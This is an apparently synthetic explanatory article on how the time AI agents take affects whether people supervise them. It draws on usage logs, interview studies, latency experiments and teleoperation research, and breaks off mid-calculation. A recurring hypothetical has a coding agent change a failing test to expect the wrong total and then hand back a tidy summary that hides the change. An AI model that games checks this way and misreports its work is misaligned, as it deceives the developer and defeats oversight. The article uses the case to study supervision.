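# How task latency changes whether humans supervise AI agents

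## From chat replies to agent runs of minutes and hours

An AI agent is an AI system that works towards a goal by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running code, searching files or sending messages. A chatbot answers within seconds, while the user is still looking at the screen, but an agent can work for minutes or hours on a single instruction, and the user often does something else in the meantime. Agents make mistakes, and the user is usually the one who has to catch them. Whether anyone does may depend on *task latency*, the time between giving an agent a task and getting back something to judge.

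Three more terms need defining because published figures count different things. A *turn* starts with the user's instruction and ends when the agent finishes, stops to ask a question or is interrupted by the user. A *run* is all the work an agent does on one delegated task, which may take one turn or many. The *trace* is the visible record of the agent's steps, reasoning and tool use.

Within a turn, the agent works in a loop in which the language model calls a tool, reads the result and calls the next tool. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) logged this loop for 43 developers and counted an average of 10.8 tool calls per request, though the median was only two. A run can include many turns and last much longer than a single turn. In the experiments in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents worked for tens of hours because a program automatically told the model to continue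 each time it ended its turn.

### One task, done two ways

Suppose a company's invoicing program charges some customers tax twice. A developer using a chatbot pastes in the function they suspect, gets a reply within seconds, reads the suggested correction, copies it into the file and runs the tests. One test fails, so the developer pastes the error message back, reads another reply, and goes on like this for perhaps half an hour. Developers sometimes paste code without reading it, but they have to be present to make each change.

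With an agent, the developer writes two sentences asking it to find the cause of the error, fix it and make sure the tests pass, then goes to a meeting. The agent searches the code, reproduces the error, edits three files and runs the tests. One test still fails, so the agent changes it to expect the wrong total, and then all the tests pass. Twenty-five minutes after the request, the agent has finished and written a tidy summary. The developer will find the altered test only by looking through the trace, where it appears around step forty.

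People use an agent *synchronously* when they wait and watch it work, and *asynchronously* when they leave and come back to a result or a question. A developer can use the same agent either way, by watching its trace for 25 minutes or by going to a meeting and checking back afterward.

Altering the test is also the kind of decision that users mostly leave to the agent. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A model classified each decision in the transcripts as the person's or the agent's. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to build, what counts as done) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (which file to edit, which command to run). A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt set off around ten actions, sometimes more than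 a hundred.

### Three clocks

The best-known number about long agent tasks is the *time horizon* published by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, by now an older model, at around 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR warned in the same note that the horizon is not how long an AI can work independently. Models usually complete the tasks they solve much faster than people do. The human times probably also overstate how long professionals would take, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, since the people who do the test tasks know less about them than professionals know about their own work.

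Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study by a company that sells analytics on software teams, mistakes hours of human labour for hours of machine time. It cites METR's finding that task length, measured in human labour, doubles every seven months, and projects from it that agents will be able to run for four hours by the end of 2026.

People are giving agents much longer tasks, measured by the time a person would need to do them. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, used an automated classifier to estimate how long requests to Codex, OpenAI's agent, would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Agents also finish more of this work alone. OpenAI estimated in November that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that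 would take a person two to four hours without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported. These figures don't measure how long the agents ran, but they matter for supervision because a job that would take a person four hours can leave a great deal to check even if the agent finished it in ten minutes.

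The second clock measures how long the agent runs, and the third measures how long it waits for a person. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, the median wait for the user's next message was 1.4 minutes, but one wait in ten exceeded 20 minutes.

Describing the invoice repair requires all three measures of time. The repair might take a person three hours, while the agent needs 25 minutes of running time. If the agent stops after five minutes to ask which tax table applies, and the developer is in a meeting for another 40, the finished repair arrives 65 minutes after the instruction. The three-hour estimate and the 65 minutes in the log are both accurate, but neither shows how long the agent worked.

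### How long turns last

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed turns in interactive Claude Code sessions from when the agent started until it stopped for any reason. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

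Two later datasets show the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues logged their own use of Claude Code and Codex for research, and Jellyfish Research drew on records of Claude Code use at companies.

| Source | Period | Median | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2025 to January 2026 | about 45 seconds | not stated | from under 25 to over 45 minutes |
| Zhu and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026 | 38 seconds | 44 minutes | not stated |
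| Jellyfish Research | spring 2026 | 1 minute | 27 minutes | 94 minutes |

The 94-minute figure may mean that the longest turns kept growing after January, but the users and methods differ too much to be sure. Jellyfish counts in whole minutes and adds one, so its median could not be below one minute.

Long turns are rare but still take up a good deal of time. The mean request in the *TraceLab* data lasted 4.3 minutes, so the longest one percent, at 44 minutes or more each, must account for at least a tenth of all agent working time. A developer who starts fifty turns a day will have one that long every other day on average.

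Anthropic acknowledged that turn length is an imperfect measure of how much an agent does alone. Turns may get shorter because a better model works faster or because an agent splits the work among several helper agents, even though the agent's independence stays the same or grows. Harder requests lengthen turns, and new users change the makeup of the user base. The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, which Anthropic took as a sign that growing trust and ambition among heavy users played a part alongside model capability.

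Longer sessions don't necessarily mean better work. In tests of robotics agents from late 2026, *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) recorded median sessions of 3 to 12 minutes for every model except DeepSeek V4, which took 29 minutes. After feedback, DeepSeek V4 improved by 6 points, while GPT-6 Sol improved by 20 with a median session of 3 minutes.

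Agents spend much of the elapsed time waiting for tools and other automated processes. Running tools took about 60% of response time in the *TraceLab* data. Jellyfish Research examined a few of the longest turns in its data and found that one agent had spent over three hours waiting for an automated build-and-test process. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, the developer Juraj Blahunka (2026) reports that agents working overnight built eleven features of a phone app in 14.6 hours, with the model itself working for 26% of that time. Idle hours make an agent look busier than it is, but they still matter for supervision because the user is just as absent while a test suite runs as while the model works. In Blahunka's setup, another agent approved the plans and merged the finished features, so no person was involved even at these natural stopping points.

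Daily totals add up the running time of agents that work in parallel, so they can exceed 24 hours. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had it running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026, and that employees at the 99th percentile reached about 71 hours a day.

There is much less evidence on always-on personal agents. Anthropic found agents in its business customers' traffic that watch an inbox for urgent messages, or wake on a regular "heartbeat" to check that a system is healthy. Its classifier rated both as highly autonomous and low in risk. Turn length is a poor measure for such agents, because they may start on a schedule and have no obvious moment at which their owner expects a result. None of the datasets above gives separate run lengths for them, and some exclude unattended work by design. Johnston and colleagues dropped turns that scripts had started,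 and Anthropic excluded non-interactive use from its later study in June 2026, while calling it a substantial share of activity. The published figures are therefore skewed towards runs that a person started at the keyboard. Nobody assigned users to short or long runs, so the figures also cannot establish how run length affects supervision.

### Agents at work outside coding

Programmers may be unusually willing to let an agent run. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied agents in use across 26 fields, most often finance, technology and corporate services. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, then focused on the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. In 68% of these systems the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. Teams said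 they deliberately limited autonomy, giving up some capability to keep the system reliable.

Two thirds of the same practitioners accept response times of minutes or longer, largely because even a slow agent is faster than the staff who did the job before. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had systems that can run asynchronously, some of them in hourly or overnight batches. Only five needed answers in real time, including teams with voice agents that have to keep pace with a conversation.

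Slow replies and long unsupervised chains of action are therefore separate things. An agent that prepares insurance paperwork overnight may return nothing for ten hours and still take only eight steps on each case. A clinician who opens one case in the morning has little to check, but two hundred cases would take much more checking. The survey's respondents described their own systems, and many came through the researchers' professional networks. Pan and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as fixed rates. A step limit also determines only when a person gets involved, not what that person examines.

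### Four kinds of oversight work, and a fifth

The closest account of what people do in practice is *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). In July and August 2025, the researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. They asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and distinguished four forms of oversight. They acknowledge that the order of their questions shaped these four categories.

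Developers do some of the work before any task begins, which the researchers call *a priori control*. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another maintained a file of standing instructions and called it the most important asset in the project. A third had hardly touched the settings and used the default mode. Next comes *co-planning*, in which the developer and the agent draft a plan. The developer splits the job into small pieces that can be tested separately, and sometimes writes the crucial lines by hand to show the agent what they want.

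*Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent's trace as it runs and stepping in. The developers rarely did this. Most never actively looked at the agent's reasoning, and those who did mostly skimmed it. Correcting an agent partway through a task did not work well. One developer found that a redirected agent would not get back on track, so they preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

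*Post hoc review*, checking the finished work, came up most often. Developers reviewed more closely when the stakes were higher. One approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. When there was a lot to review, the developers took shortcuts. They treated the agreed plan as a record of what the agent had done, took passing tests as proof of correct code, judged the work by looking over summaries, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. In the invoice case, a developer who relied on passing tests would miss the altered test.

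People can also supervise an agent by approving each action before the agent takes it. The interview study has no separate category for this. Claude Code works this way by default, although Anthropic found that experienced users more often turn approvals off and interrupt the agent instead.

The interviews offer only indirect evidence about long runs. The developers delegated fairly small tasks, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is why they could do without monitoring, since the agent finished before there was much to watch. One developer said that after thirty minutes or an hour, the agent began doing things nobody had asked for. Some developers treated an unusually long run as a warning sign, but that sign will presumably become less useful as long runs become common.

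### When supervision is effective

Measures of involvement don't show whether a person catches mistakes. Jellyfish Research defines supervision as the share of a turn during which a human is actively involved, and rates supervision as low in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. But a turn in its data ends when the user next steps in, so long turns score low almost by definition, and an hour of silent, careful reading would probably not count as supervision.

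*Effective supervision* means that a person would notice a fault that matters and change what happens. To do so, the person must have the chance to see the fault, recognise it as a fault, and still be able to change the outcome. Anthropic describes effective oversight as "being in a position to intervene when it matters", which covers the chance to see the fault and the power to act but only implies recognition.

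When the developer returns from the meeting, they can see the altered test if the list of changes includes it and they open that list. Even then they may not recognise the fault, because a new number in a test file looks like routine maintenance to anyone who does not know what the tax should have been. How much they can still correct depends on what else the agent was allowed to do in those 25 minutes. If it only edited files, the developer can undo the damage with one command, but if it also deployed the new version and sent four hundred invoices, they will find the error too late to stop the invoices going out.

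For most agent actions so far, catching a fault late may be good enough. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents of Anthropic's business customers, Anthropic's own model classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as an email to a customer, though it had no information about what happened afterwards. Long absence mainly threatens the other two tests, because the person can't see a fault as it happens and has to recognise it at the end, when there is the most to read. Limits set beforehand don't detect faults, but they can leave time to correct them. If the agent may not send invoices, a developer who spots the altered test after the meeting can still act in time.

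## What people do while the agent works

After sending an agent an instruction, a user has nothing they must do for a while and usually doesn't know how long the wait will be. They can watch the trace, think about the next step or turn to something else. Their choice affects whether they see a fault as it happens and how well they remember what they asked for when they come back. Researchers have studied waits of a few seconds since the 1960s but have only recently begun to study how people wait for agents.

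### How long people will sit still

Miller (1968), in *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions*, examined 17 kinds of exchange between a person and a computer and estimated the longest acceptable delay for most of them. Miller, a behavioural scientist at IBM, reasoned from short-term memory. Someone solving a problem holds a goal and several half-finished thoughts in mind. After about two seconds, the person becomes aware of waiting and starts to lose them.

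Miller thought that efficiency drops suddenly at the points where attention moves elsewhere, rather than falling steadily as the delay grows. For some tasks, then, a ten-second delay may be no better than one of a minute or five minutes. Miller placed one such point at about 15 seconds. An engineer who gets a calculation back within that time may stay at the terminal "in the problem-solving frame of mind". After a longer delay, the engineer fills the time with other things and may settle for a result after trying fewer alternatives. Miller advised designers to release users at that point, so that they could do other work and collect the answer when it suited them.

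People tolerate delay better after finishing a step, because finishing brings a sense of completion, which Miller called closure, and lets them drop what they were holding in mind. Someone who has just found a phone number minds an interruption less than someone who is still searching for it. Giving a complete instruction also brings closure. Miller thought that a manager who had entered a command such as a revised budget would accept a delay of minutes before it took effect, provided the system confirmed within four seconds that it had understood. Miller added that the command stays unfinished in the manager's mind to the extent that they expect to hear of a problem. People who use agents have good reason to expect problems, so they may wait less comfortably than that manager would.

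Designers today tend to use rounder numbers. Nielsen (2024), in *Time Scales of UX*, gives one second as the limit for an uninterrupted flow of thought, and ten seconds as the longest people can stay focused on a goal while nothing happens. After that, they have to reorient themselves before they can go on. These limits are rules of thumb. Miller called the 1968 figures "best calculated guesses" and wanted them tested on practised users doing real work.

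### Delaying a chatbot on purpose

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested such delays with 240 adults in the United States who already used AI assistants. Their chat page, which ran on GPT-4o, waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before starting each reply, and the text then appeared at the same speed for everyone. Each participant did three short tasks with the same delay throughout. About half of the participants created something, such as a slogan or the missing middle of an article. The others gave advice, for instance to a coworker who could not concentrate at home. A cursor pulsed until the reply began, but the page did not explain the delay.

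The delay hardly changed how people worked. Over the three tasks, they sent about six prompts when creating and five when advising, and the length of the delay made no significant difference to this. It also didn't affect how often they copied text, rewrote a prompt or started a new chat. But when the researchers asked afterwards, about 27% of those with 2-second delays said they had noticed a delay, compared with 66% at 9 seconds and 82% at 20 seconds.

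Tan and colleagues offer several explanations. People are used to pauses in conversation, which a chat resembles, and some take a pause to mean that the machine is thinking. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, about 45% wrote that it made little or no difference, and 31% wrote that they took it as a sign of deliberation or processing. Waiting also caused little disruption in this experiment. Six replies at 20 seconds each add up to two minutes in a session that typically took 25, and everything a participant needed was on one page. However, twelve people said they had changed their approach, for instance by packing more into each prompt, and seven of them had 20-second delays.

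Miller expected people to try fewer alternatives once delays passed 15 seconds. The prompt counts do not support this at 20 seconds, but the researchers chose their sample size to detect medium-sized effects and could have missed a small one.

The delay changed what people thought of the answers. Participants rated replies as more thoughtful after 9 or 20 seconds (about 6.1 on a seven-point scale) than after 2 seconds (about 5.8), although the same model wrote them all. They also rated replies as more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. Trust ratings did not differ between the delays, so the experiment gives no direct evidence that mistaking slowness for care leads users to check the work less closely.

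For studying supervision, the main weakness is that the logs don't show whether people kept looking at the chatbot. Counts of prompts and copied text show only that they kept working with it. Five participants, all with 9-second delays, mentioned using the pause to plan or reread the instructions. Others may have looked at their phones, which the data would not show.

### Staying and leaving

Agents often take longer than 20 seconds. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied waits of up to a few minutes, which they call micro-waits. They first interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily: four software engineers, four designers and four researchers. They asked each person to go through two or three recent waits one by one, instead of describing what they usually do.

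The interviewees could not tell how long a wait would last. One said a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour", which made it hard to choose what to do in the meantime. Ten of the 12 often watched the agent, hoping to catch errors or wrong assumptions. Sometimes this worked. One participant saw the agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But mostly they found the trace too dense to follow and felt they were wasting time. A participant without a technical background had given up on judging the agent's work and said, "I basically trust it." Another often failed to notice that a run had finished, despite watching for it.

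Some of those who stayed tried to plan their next step, but they could not send the agent a half-formed idea while it was working, and a new chat window had none of the running job's context. One interviewee often had several questions about the job in progress and no good place to ask them.

Leaving during a wait also caused problems. Eleven of the 12 interviewees had switched to another work task, and seven had turned to their phone or social media. They described this time as neither work nor rest. Short detours tended to last longer than the wait itself. One interviewee said the worst case was opening Twitter, which took more time than they had intended.

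These accounts seem to conflict with those of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, who rarely monitored their agents in real time. But the two groups may have behaved more alike than their accounts suggest, because a person can sit in front of a trace without following it. Even someone who reads the trace closely can be misled. One of the interviewed developers estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and said it sounded confident even then.

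### A panel that shows the agent's choices

Pu and colleagues then tested whether people would stay if they had something better to look at than the raw trace. They built Sidecar, a panel next to the agent's chat. Another language model reads the conversation, the trace and the work so far, and the panel lists decisions the agent has made without instructions from the user and directions the user might want to explore. For example, if the agent is building an app for planning a shared meal, the panel might list the formula the agent chose for calculating how many dishes to prepare. Users can also ask questions and draft their next instruction in the panel, but the panel cannot change the agent's work.

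Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with the panel and one without. Eight made sets of short video clips and eight built small web tools. The researchers encouraged them to wait as they normally would, including by doing other things. The table gives median ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Without the panel | With the panel | Statistically significant? |
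|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 76 seconds | 72 seconds | no |
| Waits in which the user left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 | no test given |
| Share of waiting time spent on other tabs | 35% | 13% | no test given |
| "My attention drifted away from the task" | 6.0 | 3.0 | yes |
| "I felt involved in what the AI was doing" | 3.5 | 5.0 | yes |
| "I understood what the AI was doing" | 4.5 | 5.0 | no |
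| Noticing decisions by the AI that the user had not requested | 5.0 | 6.0 | no |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 | yes |

Without the panel, people left the agent's tab in nearly half of the waits, although a typical wait lasted little more than a minute. One participant texted their partner, shopped for a gift, checked work messages and looked at their calendar. People were probably distracted more than the logs show, since another participant reached for their phone but stayed on the agent's tab to keep it in view.

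Whether people kept watching depended on more than the length of the wait. They switched away more in the video task, where the screen showed little besides a spinner until the clip was ready, than in the web task, where they could watch code accumulate. An agent that shows its work may therefore keep people at the screen longer, even if they cannot make much sense of what they see.

The panel clearly kept people at the screen, but it is less clear that they supervised better. Ratings for understanding what the agent was doing and for spotting choices the user had not asked for, the two closest to noticing a fault, did not improve significantly. Six participants described discovering an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. One realised that the agent was building a different game from the one they wanted and stepped in. In the task without the panel, the same person understood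 what the agent was doing only when they saw the finished interface. But the researchers did not plant any faults, so they could not count how many the participants caught or missed.

Many participants also said they paid more attention to the panel than to the code in the main chat, so they depended on what the panel's model picked out. In the invoice case from the previous section, the developer would have learned of the altered test only if the panel had listed it.

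Staying also took more mental effort. Some of it came from thinking harder about the task, which participants welcomed, but they also had to interpret the panel's suggestions and relate them to what the agent was doing. One participant described a loop of thinking ahead, in which they followed up one suggestion and then another arrived. A designer who did not write code saw little use in decisions about algorithms and would have preferred to hear about spacing and fonts. Ratings of effort and time pressure rose too, but those differences were not statistically significant after correcting for testing 11 questions at once.

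All 119 waits came from the same 16 people, so a few who often left could account for many of the 26 departures. The participants worked on set tasks with little at stake, and thinking aloud to a researcher who could see the agent's tab on their shared screen may have kept some of them at the task. Five mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest in the panel, and one session cannot show whether that interest would last. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the lists from that of the chat. The researchers compared waits with and without the panel, but they did not vary how long the agent took.

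### What coming back costs

Psychologists use the term *resumption lag* for the time a person needs to get going again after returning to a task. *Memory for Goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) offers a leading explanation. When a person turns away from a task, their memory of the goal, such as checking that tax-exempt customers still get the right total, fades unless they rehearse it. When they return, the goal has to compete with whatever they have been thinking about since. Cues can bring it back, such as a cursor that still sits in a half-finished line.

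Altmann and Trafton modeled the strength of a goal in memory as ln(*n*/√*T*), in simplified form and leaving cues aside, where *T* is the time since the person formed the goal and *n* is the number of times they have called it to mind. If they never rehearse the goal, its strength falls by the same amount each time *T* quadruples, so it fades as much between the first minute and the fourth as between 15 minutes and an hour. If the formula holds over periods this long, a user who turns away during a run of a few minutes already loses much of what they would lose by leaving for an hour.

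Christopher Monk, Trafton and Deborah Boehm-Davis (2008) tested the theory in three experiments by repeatedly interrupting people who were programming a simulated video recorder. People were slower to resume after longer interruptions and after more demanding ones. The length of an interruption also had a larger effect when the interrupting task was demanding, presumably because a demanding task left people less opportunity to rehearse their goal. The interruptions lasted at most a minute, about as long as a micro-wait, and people resumed within seconds.

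In real offices the delays are much longer. Shamsi Iqbal and Eric Horvitz (2007) logged the computer use of 27 people at Microsoft for two weeks. When an email or instant message drew people away from a task, they spent about 10 minutes on the diversion and then took another 10 to 15 minutes to return to focused work on the task. They left about a quarter of their suspended tasks for more than two hours. People who leave a task probably move through several others on the way back, as the interviewee who opened Twitter did, because fading memory alone can hardly explain such long delays.

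The three studies concern tasks that stand still while the person is away, but an agent keeps working, so the findings don't settle whether its users should stay or leave only for something undemanding. The developer in the invoice case comes back from the meeting to files that have changed, so some of the cues that would have reminded them of their goal may be gone. Even if they remember what they wanted, they still have to find out what the agent did, and resumption lag doesn't include the time that takes.

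Pu and colleagues point out that waiting for an agent also differs from the standard account of interruption, in which attention moves from one task to another and later returns. A person waiting for an agent has to keep both tasks in mind, because the agent may finish, stall or ask a question at any moment. Six of their 16 participants described having to break off a side task to deal with the agent, so switching took effort in both directions. One said, "your vigilance is everywhere". How often to check on the agent is a separate problem, and so is the way vigilance fades when an agent is usually right.

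### Understanding work done out of sight

People who come back to a finished run also have to judge work they did not see being done. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Code with Me or for Me?* by comparing a coding agent with a *copilot*, a tool that suggests code and answers questions while the developer controls each change. They recruited 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot but had never used a coding agent. In April and May 2025, each student spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with an agent, OpenHands, in random order. The tasks were hard for the time, such as fixing a bug in a large public code library.

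The students completed 60% of their tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with the copilot. A correct solution took an average of 12.5 minutes of the student's time with the agent and 25.1 minutes with the copilot. Including the time the agent spent running, the average with the agent was about 28 minutes. The students therefore got their answers no sooner with the agent, but they had nothing they needed to do for more than half of those 28 minutes.

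They also reported less mental effort with the agent. Their understanding may have suffered, since 55% said they understood the copilot's output better than the agent's. With 20 people, this result was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but the students' comments make it more believable. One said that what the agent generated "seemed kind of hidden". Another had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. A third preferred the copilot for learning what had changed, because its bad code and errors forced them to work out what was going on.

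The last comment suggests how users lose their understanding of the code. In the invoice example, the developer who used a chatbot saw the test fail and had to decide what to do about it, while the developer who used an agent came back to passing tests. An agent that fixes its own errors saves the user time but removes the moments when the user would have learned how the code works.

Chen and colleagues' experiment cannot show that absence caused the difference in understanding. An agent changes more files at once than a copilot does, and the agent was new to every participant. The researchers calculated the user's time from the gaps between the agent's actions, so they don't know whether students watched it work. One student wrote "im just kind of sitting there", which suggests that at least some stayed at the screen with little to do. Faster agents would shorten these waits but might not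 make the work easier to follow.

### Seconds, minutes and hours

Waits of seconds, minutes and hours pose different problems for supervision. A few seconds barely interrupt the exchange, and even at 20 seconds people kept prompting as before. A wait of a minute or more gives people time to leave but not enough to settle into other work. People also can't plan around the wait. Pu and colleagues tried to predict its length from the prompt and the early signs of a run, but the predictions were too inaccurate to use.

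When a run takes hours, people leave and do something else. Nielsen (2025), in *Slow AI*, compares such runs to the batch processing of the punch-card era, when people handed in a stack of cards and came back the next morning for a printout. A batch job usually held few surprises, because the cards specified what the computer should do. An agent fills in whatever its instructions left open, so the user has more to check, and after hours away they remember less clearly what they wanted. Nielsen describes returning to a finished report from Deep Research, an AI research tool, after a day of other work and struggling to remember its original purpose. The user may also have to answer a question from the agent after eight hours of doing something else.

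There is less evidence about longer waits. Tan and colleagues varied the length of waits, but only up to 20 seconds, and they note that delays of minutes or hours may work differently. Pu and colleagues measured what people did during waits of a little over a minute but did not vary the length. For runs of hours, Nielsen offers expert argument and personal experience but no measurements of what users do. Even the 25-minute invoice repair is about 20 times as long as the typical wait in Pu and colleagues' experiment, so people would probably leave more often during a run like that than they did in the experiment, which recorded 26 departures in 56 waits.

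## When to look in on a running agent

A developer in a meeting can still open the agent's trace on a laptop to check its progress. Checking too often uses up the time the agent was supposed to save, but a fault that goes unnoticed for too long can affect everything the agent does next. Engineers faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when they wanted people on Earth to operate mechanical arms on the moon. An operator would see the result of each movement only several seconds later.

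### Moving and waiting

In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) put a delay between operators and a remote gripper. Someone who steers continuously under such a delay sees the gripper still short of its target, pushes further and overshoots. Most of the operators gave up continuous steering of their own accord. They made one movement without feedback, waited to see its result, and then made the next, a strategy Ferrell called "move-and-wait".

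Work done this way is slow, but its pace is predictable. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, had already found that they could estimate how long a simple task would take with a delay from how it was performed without one. Each movement adds roughly one wait. A task that takes ten seconds and five movements without delay would take about 25 seconds with a three-second delay.

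Ferrell's gripper could only move in two directions and grasp. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) used an arm that copied the movements of the operator's arm and hand. Three students stacked blocks, moved pegs between holes and fitted plates over pegs in 360 trials, half of them with the video delayed by 3.5 seconds. All three made a move and then waited to see the result, though nobody had told them how to cope with the delay and they did not know the earlier studies.

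At first the students moved too far, but with practice they learned to judge the distance. They also looked more often where a small error mattered more. They carried a block across the table in one large, careless movement, then set it down with many small ones, waiting for the picture after each.

*Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* studied remote robotic surgery by having people guide a robot arm along a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. In early trials, their habit of moving and then pausing interfered with the study, so the researchers set a pace and a time limit to prevent it.

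With an AI agent, the information usually arrives immediately, but nobody is looking at it. The agent also keeps working between looks, whereas a remote arm mostly holds still while its operator waits. In both cases, a person decides how much happens between one look and the next. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues did something close to move-and-wait when they split a job into small pieces and tested each one before starting the next.

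### From operator to supervisor

Moving and then waiting to see the result becomes very slow when delays are long. McCandlish (1966), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, had three people use a pair of fingers on a computer screen to pick up a block and lower it into a hole. One of them needed 91 seconds on average without a delay, 127 with a 3.2-second delay, and 230 with a 12.8-second delay. McCandlish, who also took part, went from 72 seconds to 287.

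Engineers therefore looked for ways to let the machine do more between messages. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, studied how to do complicated jobs on the moon on command from Earth. Under *supervisory control*, the person hands over whole pieces of work instead of guiding each movement. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, describes a supervisor who sends goals, constraints and plans, and gets back reports of progress and difficulties, and raw sensor data on request. The machine does the work using its own sensors and some intelligence. Sheridan adds that the machine need not be far away, and the description fits a coding agent on the developer's laptop quite well.

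McCandlish tried an early version by adding three automatic routines to the simulation. One picked up the block, another found the hole, and the third lowered the block and let go. The two people who tested them sent fewer commands but didn't always save time. Without a delay, they took about 140 and 129 seconds on average with all three routines, compared with about 104 seconds each when they picked up the block by hand and left the rest to the machine. They had expected only to press switches, but they still had to judge distances and timing.

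The same thesis also tested intermittent vision, in which the screen went dark between glimpses of the work. With the most responsive version of the fingers and no delay, the three operators took 61 seconds on average with continuous vision and 80 seconds with intermittent vision. With a 3.2-second delay, they took 90 and 114 seconds. McCandlish concluded that intermittent vision did not seem to impair performance. That is fair for the number of commands, which hardly changed, but the work took longer. Operators can slow down to compensate for seeing less, but an agent keeps working at the same speed when its user looks away.

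### How often to sample

Supervisors of automatic machinery usually have several things to watch, and psychologists have studied how they divide their attention. In the 1960s, John Senders had people monitor a panel of dials whose pointers wandered at different speeds. He borrowed a theorem from communications engineering, by which a signal with no frequency above *W* cycles per second can be reconstructed from 2*W* evenly spaced samples per second. If the fastest component of a pointer's movement takes 20 seconds per cycle, a look every 10 seconds is enough to follow the pointer.

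People followed this rule fairly closely. They looked more often at the faster dials, though not as often as the theorem required, and looked at the slowest dials more often than they needed to. Whether someone checks a dial also depends partly on its pointer's position and speed, so people look more often at a pointer creeping towards the limit than at one resting in the middle.

An agent's trace records what happened between looks, whereas an observer can miss a pointer that swings past its limit and back. In the invoice example, a user who looks an hour late can still find the altered test. For most faults, then, the reason to look sooner is to limit the work built on the mistake. An agent also gives little warning, since its trace can look normal one step before it deletes the wrong file.

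*On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) also weighs the benefits of looking against the drawbacks. In its analysis, the supervisor adjusts the controls after each look, using the best information available. To estimate the benefit of a look beforehand, one can list what it might reveal, work out the best response in each case, and average the gains, weighted by how likely each case is. Looking again right away reveals little that is new, but waiting a long time leaves the supervisor acting on old information.

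By this reasoning, checking on an agent is worthless if nothing the supervisor could see would change what they do. A developer who glances at the trace on a phone during a meeting, but can't stop the agent from there, gains only reassurance or worry. Even at a desk, a supervisor's options are limited, because mid-run corrections worked badly for the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed.

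People do not follow such calculations exactly. Sheridan and Rouse asked participants to predict the output of a randomly disturbed process and found that they tended to avoid long prediction intervals, even when a long one was optimal. If people treat agents the same way, they will look in too often. However, the office workers Pu and colleagues interviewed had the opposite problem, because a short detour to social media outlasted the wait.

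### Watching the clock

Someone who leaves an agent running also has to remember to check it while busy with something else. The psychologists Stephen Ceci and Urie Bronfenbrenner studied a household version of this problem in 1985. They asked children aged 10 and 14 to take cupcakes out of an oven, or to disconnect a battery charger, after 30 minutes. The children could play a video game while they waited. They had to turn around to see the clock, so the researchers could count how often they checked it.

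At home, the children typically looked at the clock several times in the first few minutes, then largely ignored it, and checked it often again as the half hour ran out. Ceci and Bronfenbrenner suggested that the early looks helped the children calibrate their sense of time, so they could then play without worrying. In an unfamiliar laboratory, the children generally looked more often, and most did not show the same lull in the middle.

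Unlike the children, who knew that the cupcakes needed 30 minutes, users of agents rarely know how long a run will take, so they can't wait until near the end to check. Notifying the user when the agent finishes or has a question can replace the final burst of checking. But an agent that is confidently doing the wrong thing won't finish early or ask a question, so the user still has to decide when to check for mistakes.

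### What a look is worth

A small calculation makes the trade-off clearer. The numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them for real agents.

Suppose that a look takes the user *c* minutes, including opening the trace, reading it and the resumption lag in getting back to what they were doing. Faults arise at random at an average rate of *r* per minute. Each minute that a fault goes uncorrected adds *k* minutes of rework, because the agent keeps building on it. For now, assume that every look finds every fault.

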